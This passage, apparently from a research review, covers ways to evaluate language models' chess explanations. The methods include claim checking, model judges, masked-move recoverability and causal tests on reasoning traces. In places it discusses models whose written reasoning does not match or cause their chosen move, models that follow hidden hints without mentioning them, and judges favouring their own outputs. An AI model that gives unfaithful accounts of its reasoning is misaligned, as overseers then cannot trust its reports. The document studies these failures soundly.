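A model could lower this error by giving win rates only for easy moves. To prevent that, the researchers count a missing win rate as an error of 100 points. They count repeated analyses of the same move only once. The penalty causes the same problem that illegal moves caused in average centipawn loss. If nine estimates are each 10 points off and the tenth is missing, the average error is 19 points, and nobody can tell from that number whether the model estimates badly or sometimes omits estimates. It would be better to report the share of missing estimates separately.

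*Overlap with the principal variation* is the fraction of moves in the predicted continuation that match the engine's. If the engine expects Kf8 and then Rb7 after Re7, while the model predicts Kf8 and then Re1, the overlap is one half. This measure applies exact match to a whole line, so it has the same drawback. Re1 gets no credit even if it is nearly as good as Rb7.

The *no-mistake rate*, which Bhaskar and colleagues used for QUEEN, avoids that problem because any reasonable continuation passes. It is the share of predicted lines in which no move lowers the win rate by 10 points or more compared with the engine's choice. But the definition sets no minimum length, and longer lines are more likely to contain a mistake, so two models' rates are comparable only if their lines are about equally long. If each move has a 95% chance of being sound, independently of the others, a line of five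 moves passes 77% of the time and a line of ten moves 60%.

### The three answers, claim by claim

The three answers to the Re8 position contain six claims that a program can check.

| Answer | Claim | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Re8 | The rook gives check along the back row | Play the move and test for check | True |
| (a) Re8 | Black's pawns shut the king in | Look up f7, g7 and h7 | True |
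| (a) Re8 | The knight cannot block | List the squares the knight attacks: f8 is not among them | True |
| (a) Re8 | The knight cannot capture the rook | Same list: e8 is not among them | True |
| (b) Re8 | The rook pins the knight | Look for a line through the rook, the knight and a more valuable piece | False |
| (c) Re7 | The rook attacks the f7 pawn | List the squares a rook on e7 attacks | True |

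Answer (a) scores four out of four, (b) zero out of one and (c) one out of one. Referenced-move accuracy is 100% for all three because Re8 and Re7 are both legal, so that measure would not detect the false pin.

Answer (a) also shows a weakness of fixed rules, because it never uses the word "checkmate". A chess player would infer the mate from the four claims, but a program that looks for a stated mate would find none and give no credit for it under Kim, Wang and colleagues' rule for missing claims.

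Answer (c) gets full marks despite leaving out the mate. To catch such omissions, an evaluator needs a list of points that a good explanation should mention. Hebbar and colleagues made such lists for 125 positions, drawing on a chess textbook and annotated online studies, and had experts review them. Suppose the list for this position says that Re8 gives check along the back row, that the pawns confine the king and that the knight cannot help. Answer (a) covers all three points, and the other two cover none.

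The models did worst on coverage. Even the highest scorer, Claude Opus 4.7 with tools, mentioned only 58.3% of the listed points. In one position, a queen check forces White's king to g1, and a rook sacrifice then wins White's queen. One commentary gave exactly that sequence. Another praised the same check and described the pressure on the king, and the researchers found no factual errors in it, but its coverage was zero because it didn't mention the sacrifice.

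Each list is only one expert's view of a position, so a commentary that follows a different but equally sound plan gets no credit. Still, the lists were not impossibly demanding, since coverage rose to 83.1% when Hebbar and colleagues took the best commentary for each position, whichever model wrote it.

Hebbar and colleagues also checked whether a commentary recognised a bad move as bad. Of 265 moves, 41 were clear mistakes or blunders. GPT-5.4 without tools criticised 39 moves, but only five of those were among the 41. With tools it identified all 41. Without an engine, GPT-5.4 usually wrote about a blunder as if it were a reasonable move. Answer (c) does the same with the missed mate, but this test would exclude that move. Missing the mate lowers the win rate by about 14 points by the earlier estimate, and the test leaves out moves that lower it by 10 to 20 points because people often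 disagree with the engine about them.

### Giving the text to a model judge

Claim checking is a poor test of whether an explanation is clear or whether its true statements are worth making, so evaluators often use a model judge for these qualities. *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* (Kim, Goh and colleagues, 2024) introduced the rubric that later chess studies borrowed. A GPT model scores a comment from 1 to 5 on relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency, one at a time. For relevance and completeness, the prompt also includes Stockfish's evaluation as a hint. The final score is an average weighted by the probability the judge gives each score, so a judge that puts 60% on a 4 and 40% on a 5 gives 4.4.

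To validate the rubric, the researchers recruited five players with chess.com ratings above 1500. Each spent about four hours scoring 250 comments, five for each of 50 moves. The players also scored correctness, which the judge does not.

| Criterion | What earns a high score | Correlation between judge and players | Agreement among players (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Only information that bears on the move | 0.40 | 0.24 |
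| Completeness | Every critical point on the board | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Clarity | Specific statements, nothing vague | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Fluency | Well-built sentences that follow from one another | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| Correctness | Accurate analysis | Not scored by judge | 0.54 |

A correlation of 1 would mean the judge's scores rise and fall exactly with the players', and 0 would mean they are unrelated. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect agreement. The judge did much better than older measures that count words shared with a reference comment, most of which had correlations near or below zero. But the players hardly agreed with one another on the four things the judge scores, and agreed most on correctness, which the judge does not score.

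That omission matters for comments by GPT-4o. On a scale from 0 to 1, the players gave them 0.84 for fluency and 0.36 for correctness, the lowest correctness score of the five sources. For relevance, the players gave them 0.49, slightly less than the 0.52 they gave comments that people had posted on a chess forum. The judge's relevance score for the forum comments was almost the same as the players', at 0.51, but its score for GPT-4o, a model from its own family, was far too high, at 0.79.

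Hebbar and colleagues tested the same rubric on 1,948 newer commentaries. In 451 of them, at least half of the checkable parts were false according to ACT-Eval, yet the rubric's judge gave a third of these a relevance score of 4 or more. For GPT-5.4 without tools, 96.9% of the mostly false commentaries got such a score, the same share as for all its commentaries. For Qwen3-8B the figures were 8.0% and 7.4%. The judge's scores reflected which model wrote better prose, but for a given model they barely depended on whether the text was true. Hebbar and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but the result rests on ACT-Eval's rejections, which their human players mostly confirmed.

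Kim, Wang and colleagues reported much better agreement when they adapted the rubric to reasoning traces. One person rated 50 traces, and the rank correlations between that person's scores and Claude Opus 4.6's ranged from 0.69 for completeness to 0.89 for relevance, with clarity and fluency both slightly above 0.8. But the researchers had chosen traces that covered the full range of scores, and it is easier to agree on how to rank very good and very bad texts than similar ones. With only one rater, they also couldn't measure how much people's ratings differ.

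The three judges differed considerably in strictness. For one set of traces, the average fluency score was 3.66 from GPT-4o, 3.38 from Gemini 3 Flash and 2.27 from Claude Opus 4.6. The judges mostly ranked the training methods in the same order, so comparing methods under one judge can be useful even when the score itself means little.

### How far a judge agreed with two experts

Dionisopoulos and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b score traces from 1 to 10 on efficacy (how well the trace reasons), efficiency (how economically it reasons) and faithfulness. Faithfulness, as they use the term, is whether the final answer fits the reasoning. It corresponds to agreement as defined earlier and does not measure what caused the move. Two authors graded samples without knowing which model had written them.

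| Criterion | Correlation with expert 1 (96 traces) | Correlation with expert 2 (73 traces) |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Efficiency | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Faithfulness (agreement) | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Sum of all three | 0.57 | 0.39 |

All of these correlations are statistically significant, which only means that they are unlikely to be zero. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one set of scores that the other accounts for. For faithfulness, that share is 46% with the first expert and 18% with the second, and for efficacy it is 17% and 6%. At least by the first expert's standard, the judge was fairly good at noticing when a trace argued for one move and the model played another. It was poor at telling good chess reasoning from bad. The first task is probably easier because a reader can often do it without knowing much chess.

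Dionisopoulos and colleagues had told the judge to ignore whether statements were true, because they measured that separately. As a result, untrained Qwen2.5-7B averaged 6.3 for reasoning quality, ahead of Llama 4 Maverick at 5.8, even though only 12% of the moves Qwen mentioned were legal. They warn readers to look at the two measures together.

### What else can sway a judge

Dionisopoulos and colleagues left gpt-oss-120b's own traces out of the comparison with experts, because language models tend to favour their own writing. The best recent measurement of this comes from medicine. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, and then had each model rank all eight answers without knowing who wrote them. For each answer they calculated

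self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it.

Both terms concern the same answer, so a model gets no credit here for writing better answers than its rivals. All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The effect persisted without the rubric, and revealing who wrote each answer reduced it by only about 0.09 places. GPT-5.6-Sol, which graded QUEEN, was one of the eight judges. The effect may be larger or smaller in chess.

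A judge model may be biased even towards a different model from the same company. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work in which judges favoured models from their own family, and points out that this bias can look like a real difference in quality in a simple comparison of scores.

Style also influences the scores. When Kim, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini's scores as a training reward, the model drifted towards an informal, thinking-aloud style. They suspect that the judge scored self-questioning as if it were careful reasoning.

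Knowing the engine's verdict can also affect how a judge scores an explanation. ACT-Eval's results with and without tools show that judges need some help with the board. But a judge that knows Re8 is mate may be lenient about the false pin in answer (b), and one that knows Re7 misses mate may mark down answer (c) for its move rather than its explanation. The explanation score then partly measures move quality, so explanations and moves will seem to match in quality more closely than they do. Kim, Wang and colleagues saw something like this with Gemini 3 Flash, which gave very high relevance scores in positions with a checkmate and very low ones elsewhere, apparently because it treated finding the mate as sufficient justification.

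An evaluator can test for this by having the judge score the same explanation with the true engine verdict, with a false one, and with no verdict. If the score changes, the judge is partly grading the move. It is safer to let the judge look up pieces, attacks and legal moves but hide the engine's verdict on the move.

### QUEEN: the strongest player with the weaker prose

In a study of QUEEN published in October 2026, Bhaskar and colleagues at Princeton use both methods on the same models. QUEEN combines a nearly superhuman chess network from the Leela family with the language model SmolLM3-3B. Extra layers let the language model use the chess network's internal representation of the board at every word it writes.

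The researchers first trained these layers on questions with answers that a program can verify, such as which pieces stand on a file, which moves are legal and what the board will look like up to eight moves later. The system answered between 96% and almost 100% of new questions correctly, depending on the type. It then learned to write explanations from examples by GPT-5.6-Sol. Sol wrote 15,000, and the researchers kept 8,602 after removing those with illegal or bad moves. At this stage the system's rating was 1782. The rating of 514 for a version without the chess network comes from the same stage, so it should be compared with 1782, not with the finished system's 2697.

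QUEEN then went through seven rounds of self-improvement, training on merged versions of its own analyses, usually about 250,000 per round. Qwen3.8-27B merged the analyses and was instructed not to add chess knowledge. QUEEN's rating rose in six of the seven rounds.

Bhaskar and colleagues evaluate an explanation on three axes. *Accuracy* is the quality of the recommended move, measured by a rating from 32 games against eight engines. *Substantiation* is whether the predicted line is sound, measured by the no-mistake rate on 1,000 tactical puzzles and 1,000 positions from ordinary games. *Coherence* is the quality of the prose. A GPT-5.6-Sol judge scores it from 1 to 5 in three parts: structural coherence for the moves and lines discussed, conceptual coherence for the ideas and patterns, and fluency.

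| Model | Rating | Puzzles: sound first move / whole line | Ordinary positions: sound first move / whole line | Structural | Conceptual | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 2697 | 91.6% / 68.8% | 97.1% / 66.6% | 3.51 | 2.76 | 4.45 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 2201 | 82.5% / 66.9% | 89.0% / 63.0% | 3.55 | 3.30 | 4.98 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 2071 | 81.9% / 65.1% | 86.8% / 61.5% | 3.51 | 3.61 | 4.99 |
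| GPT-5.6-Luna | 1822 | 53.5% / 35.6% | 73.6% / 47.1% | 2.82 | 2.94 | 4.96 |
| C1-4B | 514 (lost every game) | 43.2% / – | 38.8% / – | 2.48 | 2.16 | 4.94 |

QUEEN's lead shrinks from left to right. Its rating is almost 500 points higher than Gemini's, and it finds a sound first move in puzzles 9 percentage points more often. But its whole line is sound only 2 percentage points more often, a gap that chance could produce with 1,000 puzzles. Dividing the rate of sound lines by the rate of sound first moves gives the share of sound first moves that are followed by a sound line. In puzzles this is 75% for QUEEN, 81% for Gemini and 79% for Sol. Part of the reason may be that QUEEN finds the first move in harder puzzles, where the rest of the line is harder too. Even so, its advantage in substantiation comes from choosing better first moves, and there is no sign that it calculates further ahead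 after them.

The order of the top three reverses completely on conceptual coherence. A score of 3 on the judge's scale means that an explanation is generally correct but has serious errors about patterns, and 2 means that such errors dominate. In a sample that Bhaskar and colleagues print, QUEEN writes that Black's knight on f8 is still on its starting square. Black's knights start on b8 and g8, so a one-line rule would catch the error. QUEEN had earlier answered questions about the board almost perfectly, so it could evidently extract the right facts from the chess network when asked and still write false ones in running prose.

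Bhaskar and colleagues' explanation is that the self-improvement rounds lead to better lines but cannot teach QUEEN to describe patterns it has never seen described, and that invented patterns can survive the merging.

They nevertheless conclude that QUEEN produces "higher-quality explanations than prior methods and frontier language models", because they hold that an explanation can be only as good as the move it explains. That is reasonable for a student who wants advice, since a clear argument for a blunder is bad advice. But it makes the move part of the explanation's score. A test of whether explanations match the quality of actions has to score the explanation separately from the move, or the two will partly match by definition. When only the prose is judged, QUEEN's explanations are worse than those of two models that it would easily beat.

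The weakest part of the study is the judge, Sol, which also wrote QUEEN's first training examples and competed against QUEEN. Bhaskar and colleagues report no check of its scores against scores from human players. Self-preference could explain Sol's lead over Gemini in conceptual coherence but not Gemini's lead over QUEEN, since any bias towards text like Sol's own would have helped QUEEN. The judge also saw Stockfish's best lines and a check of the model's line for blunders, which should have favoured the strongest player if it had any effect. The instructions gave QUEEN a further advantage by telling the judge to excuse its unusual symbols for pieces and squares and its habit of confusing light and dark squares, though these quirks also made its text easy to recognise.

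The paper says structural coherence includes whether an explanation considers reasonable alternatives and critical lines, but the judge's instructions cover only illegal and mistaken moves, so an explanation that discusses little can score well. QUEEN discussed 30.0 half-moves per explanation and Sol 23.8, and Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that this gave the judge more chances to find fault. The fluency scale hardly separates the models, and C1-4B scored 4.94 on it despite losing all 32 of its games.

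Bhaskar and colleagues also trained a version that started from template sentences instead of Sol's explanations. The templates were based on Stockfish's older, hand-written evaluation rules. After three rounds of self-improvement, this version was rated 2497 and QUEEN 2346, so strong play did not depend on Sol's examples. They report only this version's playing strength. Having a judge from another company score its prose alongside QUEEN's would show how much of QUEEN's conceptual score comes from imitating Sol and how much from the later rounds of self-improvement.

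## Testing whether the explanation points to the move played

An explanation can describe the board accurately and still support a move the model didn't make. The most direct test of agreement is to extract the move that the explanation identifies as best and compare it with the move played. This requires only the transcript, not an engine or access to the model, but extracting the move is the hard part.

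### Extracting the conclusion

A model that weighs several actions names all of them, so a program extracting its conclusion can easily pick the wrong one. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) measured how much this matters in simulated Texas hold'em. In one prompt, Wang told the models to think step by step, write a line beginning with "DECISION", and then give the action in a fixed format. One program extracted the conclusion by searching the prose for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call" and keeping the last match, while another read the decision line.

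| Model | Phrase search: conclusion found | Phrase search: mismatch | Decision line: conclusion found | Decision line: mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 51% | 26.4% | 95% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 76% | 22.0% | 100% | 1.8% |

According to the phrase search, about a quarter of the moves contradicted the model's own conclusion. Most of these apparent contradictions came from sentences such as "I could call here, but raising is stronger", which mention two actions and recommend one.

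The decision line avoids this problem but also makes the test easier to pass. The model writes the line just before the action, so it only has to repeat one word. If the reasoning supports a raise but the model then writes "call" twice, it still passes. Wang therefore also checked whether the decision followed from the numbers and rule the model had written down, and found far more failures at that step.

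A low mismatch rate can also be misleading when data are missing. DeepSeek-Reasoner had a mismatch rate of 1.4%, but only 62% of its answers contained a decision line. If all the remaining answers had been mismatches, the true rate would be about 39%. That is very unlikely, but it is a good reason to report how many conclusions the program found.

Some chess studies use an output format that makes the chosen move easy to extract. The traces in Kim, Wang and colleagues' study end with a fixed sentence naming the best move, and QUEEN, the chess model from Bhaskar and colleagues, gives its move in a separate field after the prose. Kim, Wang and colleagues also check whether the chosen move is the one with the highest win rate in the trace. A trace that gives Re8 100% and Re7 86% but ends by choosing Re7 fails. A trace that evaluates only Re7 and then chooses it passes automatically, so the result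 means little unless the number of moves compared is also reported.

An evaluator needs a person or a language model to find the conclusion in free text. *VIDEOP2R* (2025), a study of models that answer questions about videos, asked people to extract the answers from 400 reasoning traces. They agreed 95% of the time, and most disagreements came from unclear traces in which the model seemed to be guessing. Claude 3.7 extracted the answer with 96.5% accuracy. These were multiple-choice questions, whereas a chess player often has dozens of moves to choose from.

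The final action can also be hard to extract. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) shows an output from which different extraction rules produced different answers. One rule missed the final answer because of its formatting and extracted an answer from the reasoning instead. An agreement test that used such a rule would compare the reasoning with itself.

### Texts with no conclusion, or nothing else

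Some explanations never reach a conclusion. In a trace printed by Dionisopoulos and colleagues, the model suggests moving the king to f2, then discusses activating the rooks, and stops. It then played b2b3, a pawn move it had not mentioned. Their model judge gave the trace 1 out of 10 for agreement. The low score is reasonable, but the model had not settled on a different move either. If an evaluator counts such a trace as a mismatch, the mismatch rate combines models that act against their reasoning with models that hardly reason at all.

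*Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (Santano, 2026) distinguishes these cases. Its list of mismatches includes reasoning that reaches one conclusion before the model gives another, reasoning that never engages with the question, and reasoning too thin to have led to the answer. The last two were the most common in transcripts from AI safety tests. Some of these may not have been failures of the model, because Gemini 3.1 Pro provided only a summary of its reasoning, and one DeepSeek answer that the judge flagged had no visible reasoning.

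Scoring also needs a category for mixed reasoning. The judge in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) gives 2 if the reasoning clearly supports the action taken, 1 if it is ambiguous or supports several actions, and 0 if it clearly supports a different action. The prompt calls this a "factual correctness score", which could lead the judge to grade the quality of the poker instead of whether the reasoning matches the action.

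At the other extreme, an explanation may only repeat the move. "Re8 is best because it is the strongest move" agrees with Re8 but gives no reason for it. An evaluator therefore has to hide the move's name in the explanation to test whether the reasons themselves point to that move.

### Hiding the move's name

*Recoverability* is how often a reader can infer the move from its explanation after the move's name is removed. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) uses a related test for students' wrong answers in mathematics. A model receives flawed reasoning without its final answer and must continue it without correcting the mistake. The test counts how often the model reaches the student's answer, and separately how often it repairs the reasoning and reaches the correct one.

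Chess needs the same distinction, because a reader may solve the position instead of following the explanation. The three answers to the Re8 position show what can happen:

| Reason left after masking | Reader who follows the reason | Reader who solves the position | Move played |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) The rook checks along the back row, and Black has no defence | Re8, the only check | Re8 | Re8 |
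| (b) It pins the knight | Perhaps Rb1 or Re6, which attack the knight, since no move pins it | Re8 | Re8 |
| (c) It attacks the f7 pawn | Re7, the only move that does so | Re8 | Re7 |

The reader who solves the position recovers the move in (b) even though the reason is false. The same reader misses the move in (c), even though the reason identifies it exactly. Whether the reader recovers the move therefore depends on how they use the explanation as well as on what it contains.

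Parfenova carried out the test on a larger scale:

1. For each of the 200 endgame puzzles, which had difficulty ratings from 500 to 2000, GPT-4.1-mini gave a move and an explanation under the brief, calculation and teaching prompts. The explanations averaged 44, 146 and 117 words.
2. A program applied a "strict" mask, which removes move notation and other direct mentions of the move.
3. Another model, the decoder, received the board and the masked explanation and guessed the move. Parfenova used GPT-4.1-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B as decoders.
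4. Parfenova compared each guess with the move GPT-4.1-mini had generated and, separately, with the reference move.

Recoverability is the number of correct guesses divided by the number of explanations. The ranges below cover the three prompts:

| Decoder | Generated move recovered | Reference move recovered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 38–40% | 6–9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7–8% | 0.5–2.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 6–10% | 1–2% |

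When allowed to name three moves, GPT-4.1-mini as the decoder included the generated move 46% to 52% of the time. The calculation prompt produced the longest explanations, but they were no easier to decode.

All three decoders recovered the generated move more often than the reference move. Parfenova concludes, rightly, that the explanations communicate the model's choice much better than the correct choice. But GPT-4.1-mini played the reference move in only 7% to 9.5% of the puzzles, so even a decoder that always recovered the generated move would usually have missed the reference move. The right-hand column therefore mostly reflects how badly GPT-4.1-mini played.

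The 38–40% is hard to interpret because GPT-4.1-mini was reading its own explanations, and it might have chosen the same move from the board alone. Parfenova ran a board-only control to test this, but only with Llama and Qwen.

Many of the moves to be recovered were also illegal. Parfenova left out answers without a readable move but apparently kept those with an illegal one. With the calculation prompt, the test included 195 explanations, but only 83 of GPT-4.1-mini's moves were legal. A decoder that always named a legal move could therefore have recovered at most 43% of the moves. It would be better to report recoverability separately for legal moves.

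### What the decoders could do without the explanation

Parfenova ran the controls on 50 of the puzzles, with about 150 explanations across the three prompts. The figures show how often each decoder's first guess was the generated move.

| What the decoder received | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Board only | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Explanation only | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Board and strictly masked explanation | 7.3% | 2.0% |
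| Board and maximally masked explanation | 7.3% | 2.7% |
| Board and random explanation from another puzzle | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Board and unmasked explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |

The strictly masked explanation raised Llama's score by 2.6 percentage points, from about seven correct guesses to eleven, and Qwen's by 1.3 points, from one to three. Parfenova's confidence intervals for these gains include zero. Unmasked explanations gave a much higher score because the decoder could usually copy the move from the text.

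Llama also named the reference move about eight times when it was given the strictly masked explanation, and never when it was given only the board. Some of these may be the same guesses as before, since GPT-4.1-mini sometimes played the reference move. If so, part of the small gain came from positions where GPT-4.1-mini had found the solution.

Many of the decoders' answers contained no readable move, and Parfenova counted these as failures. Llama gave a readable move 51% of the time with the board alone, 44% with the strictly masked explanation and 88% with the unmasked one. Qwen's rates were 38%, 37% and 83%. The unmasked explanation therefore also made the decoders more likely to answer in the required form. Among readable answers only, Llama recovered 9% of the moves from the board alone, 17% with strict masking and 78% without masking. The gap between strict masking and no masking remains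 large, so formatting does not explain it.

In the test on all 200 puzzles, the same two decoders had given a readable move at least 94% of the time when the explanations were strictly masked. Something about the setup must have changed, so comparing the two sets of results is risky.

Subtracting the board-only score is a standard way to measure what an explanation adds. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) calls the difference the simulatability gain:

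gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it.

The subtraction removes guesses that the decoder would have got right without the explanation, but not guesses copied from it. To address copying, *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) separates explanations that let a reader predict the answer from the explanation alone from those that don't. It calculates the gain in accuracy for each group and averages the two gains equally. Suppose 80 of 100 explanations reveal the move and raise accuracy by 70 points, while the other 20 raise it by 10. The ordinary average is 58 points and the adjusted one is 40. The adjustment stops the more common kind of explanation from dominating the score, but explanations that reveal the answer still get half the weight.

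Masking is meant to remove the leaks. After strict masking, Parfenova's program still found clues in 56.7% of the 60 explanations it checked, mainly because that mask leaves in words such as "promotion". If only one pawn is about to promote, that word nearly gives away the move. The maximal mask also removes square names, phrases that place a piece on a square, and words about promotion. After maximal masking, the program found no clues, though it could detect only the kinds it was written to look for.

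### Scoring every legal move

A decoder's guess shows only its favourite move, while a change further down its list stays hidden. Parfenova therefore had Qwen2.5-32B score every legal move in the same 50 puzzles. Language models write a move such as e1e8 in several pieces, called tokens. If c is the text given to the model and t₁, t₂ and so on are the tokens of move m, the score is

score(m | c) = Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | c, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁).

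Parfenova calculated each move's score with the board alone, then again after adding GPT-4.1-mini's explanation or one from another puzzle. The table gives the number of puzzles, out of 50, in which the reference move had one of the three highest scores.

| Prompt behind the explanation | Board only | With maximally masked explanation | With random explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 21 | 18 | 13 |
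| Calculation | 20 | 21 | 11 |
| Teaching | 18 | 18 | 15 |

The masked explanations did not reliably change the rank of the reference move. Random explanations lowered it by 16 percentage points for the brief prompt (confidence interval 4 to 30) and 18 points for the calculation prompt (6 to 30), but by only 6 points for the teaching prompt.

Irrelevant chess text can therefore mislead a model about the position it is given, which is a risk for anyone who gives one model's explanation to another for a second opinion. But the experiment measured the effect on Qwen as a reader, not how GPT-4.1-mini chose its moves.

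It is also unclear which part of the random text made the results worse. If the text still contained move names from another board, Qwen may have been influenced by those squares rather than by the reasoning. Masking the random explanations, or replacing them with unrelated prose of the same length, would help separate these effects. The measure is also noisy, since the board-only results range from 18 to 21 even though no explanation was present.

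Unmasked explanations had the opposite effect on the generated move. They raised the number of puzzles in which it ranked first from 4 to 25 (50%) for the brief prompt, from 5 to 20 (40%) for calculation and from 5 to 30 (60%) for teaching. These percentages are almost the same as the shares of GPT-4.1-mini's moves that were legal in the full set. Only legal moves were ranked, so the unmasked text probably brought nearly every generated move that was legal to the top. It did not improve the rank of the reference move.

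Parfenova also found that explanations were no easier to decode in positions where a model ranked the reference move highly. When Mistral-7B ranked the moves, recoverability was 35% for reference moves ranked first, 32% for those ranked second or third, 41% for those ranked fourth or fifth, and 30% for those ranked lower.

### Familiar endgame ideas

Chess teachers explain endgames through recurring ideas, or motifs, such as promoting a pawn or placing a rook behind it. Parfenova checked whether each explanation mentioned a motif typical of the type of endgame being explained, and compared how often the move could be recovered from the explanation and how often the move was correct.

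| Endgame | Typical motif mentioned? | Explanations | Generated move recovered | Move correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn | No | 27 | 25.9% | 11.1% |
| Pawn | Yes | 93 | 54.8% | 14.0% |
| Rook | No | 35 | 40.0% | 14.3% |
| Rook | Yes | 130 | 52.0% | 9.2% |

In pawn endgames, explanations that mentioned a typical motif were about twice as easy to decode as those that didn't, but their moves were hardly more often correct. In rook endgames, they were also easier to decode, but their moves were correct slightly less often. Mentioning a typical motif is therefore a poor sign that the move is good. The differences in correctness are tiny in absolute terms, since the first row contains only three correct moves and the third only five.

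The strict mask may explain part of the effect on recoverability, because it leaves in the word "promotion", one of the typical motifs in pawn endgames. An explanation that mentions promotion may be easier to decode because it reveals which pawn will move, even if the reasoning is poor. When Parfenova accounted for other features of the explanations and puzzles, the link between motifs and recoverability was small and could have been zero. Repeating the comparison with the maximal mask would show how much of the effect depends on such words.

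### Why a low or high score can mislead

A low score may mean that the decoder was weak. When asked to solve the puzzles themselves, Llama-3.3-70B gave a legal move in at most 10% of them and Qwen3-32B in at most 6.5%. Decoders that struggle to name a legal move are unlikely to infer the right one from a board and a subtle hint. Their success with unmasked text shows that they could copy a move, which is much easier than inferring one.

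The mask may also have removed the reason for the move. "The pawn promotes before the king can catch it" may be the whole point of a pawn move, and little of it remains without the word "promotes". Reporting results for both masks makes sense because the strict mask leaves too many clues and the maximal mask may delete good reasoning. The choice of mask made almost no difference here, but there were so few correct guesses that it could hardly have mattered.

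Even a faithful explanation can fail to show which move was played. If a model chose Re8 because the position resembled others it had seen, "this looked familiar" would be an honest account of its choice, but no reader could infer Re8 from it.

A stronger decoder creates the opposite problem. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked language models to predict the output of text classifiers, with and without explanations. The classifier had got half of the test items wrong, so always giving the correct label would have scored 50%. Even without explanations or examples of the classifier's behaviour, the models scored above 70% on several datasets. Explanations usually added little, though they helped more when the task was hard. The researchers suspect that the models were mostly solving the classification task and ignoring the explanations.

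They also replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_1". An "explanation" that only revealed which class each label stood for then beat every real explanation method. They recommend including this kind of leak as a baseline, testing more items that the explained model got wrong, and using several readers.

In chess, GPT-5.6-Sol finds a sound first move in 82% of tactical puzzles. If it were used as a decoder, it would often name the reference move regardless of the explanation, so it would appear to interpret good players' explanations much better than weak players'. Parfenova's test largely avoids this problem because GPT-4.1-mini got more than 90% of the puzzles wrong. For a stronger player, an evaluator could use positions with several nearly equal moves, where even a perfect engine could not tell from the board alone which one the player chose.

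Another way to avoid leaks is to change the position. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the reader sees a model's answer and explanation, then predicts how the model will answer a slightly different question. Suppose the black knight in the Re8 position stood on c7, where it could capture a rook on e8. Someone who believed answer (a) would predict that the model would no longer play Re8, which they could not predict from the original move alone. Parfenova shifted a king or pawn in 25 puzzles, and Mistral-7B changed its move in 96% of the altered positions, but too few moves were recoverable to show any change in that score.

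A high score would still not show that an explanation is faithful, because a justification made up afterwards can be just as easy to decode. Santano makes the same point about agreement in general. A clear mismatch is more informative, because reasoning that supports one move cannot fully explain why the model played another.

Parfenova's strongest finding is that, in these puzzles, Llama and Qwen identified moves mostly from the move's name or another direct clue in the explanation. The study can't establish how much more current models' explanations contain, because its models date from 2024 and 2025, all its recoverability results concern endgames, and its main controls cover only 50 puzzles.

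## Testing whether the written reasoning produced the move

Even when an explanation clearly points to Re8, the model may have chosen the move for other reasons. To test whether the written reasoning caused the move, an evaluator has to change something and see whether the move changes too.

With x for the input, t for the trace and y for the answer, as before, the evaluator can keep x, replace t with an altered version t′, and measure

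effect = p(y | x, t) − p(y | x, t′).

If the model plays Re8 95% of the time after its own trace and 30% of the time after the altered one, the effect is 65 percentage points.

When the explanation comes after the move, the evaluator can only change the input and see whether the move responds as the explanation implies. The same limit applies to commercial models that show users only a summary of their reasoning trace.

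### Five changes an evaluator can make

Answer (a) is that Re8 is mate because the pawns shut the king in and the knight can't block the check or capture the rook. The table shows how the main tests apply to this answer.

| Test | Example | If the move changes | If the move stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the trace short | Stop after "the rook checks along the back row" and ask for a move | The missing text mattered | The model did not need the missing text for this move |
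| Insert an error | Add "the knight can capture on e8" | The model relies on what the trace says | The model ignored the error or corrected it |
| Replace the trace | Use reasoning that led to a different move on another board | The text can override the board | The board outweighed the text |
| Change the board | Put the knight on c7, where it can capture on e8 | The choice depends on the knight, as the explanation implies | The model probably didn't check the knight |
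| Add a hint | Write "a grandmaster recommends Re7" in the prompt | The hint influenced the choice, so a complete explanation should mention it | There is no influence to mention |

Two papers from 2023 shaped these tests. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues) put biasing cues in prompts and found that models often followed the cues without mentioning them. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues) altered the model's written reasoning. One of its tests cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked the model for an answer. If the answer stops changing early on, the model probably wrote the rest after settling on a conclusion. Researchers call this post-hoc reasoning.

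Lanham and colleagues point out that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful. A model might find the checkmate at once and then accurately describe what it found. Reasoning that affects the answer can also be unfaithful, because a longer trace gives the model more computation before it answers, which could help regardless of what the words mean. An evaluator who cuts sentences from the trace can check for this by replacing them with filler of the same length.

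The result of inserting an error is easier to interpret if the model can keep writing afterwards. If it continues with "but the knight on b6 does not reach e8", it has rejected the false sentence, but if it continues as though the sentence were not there, it may have ignored the error.

Changing the board works best with two altered positions. A model that chose Re8 for the reasons in answer (a) should abandon the move when the knight is on c7 but keep it when the knight is on a4, where Re8 is still mate. If the model changes its move in both positions, its choices may just be unstable.

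The same method can test the false pin in answer (b). If the evaluator removes the knight, Re8 is still mate but there is nothing to pin. A model that still plays Re8 did not need the pin to choose it, although the pin may have been one of several reasons.

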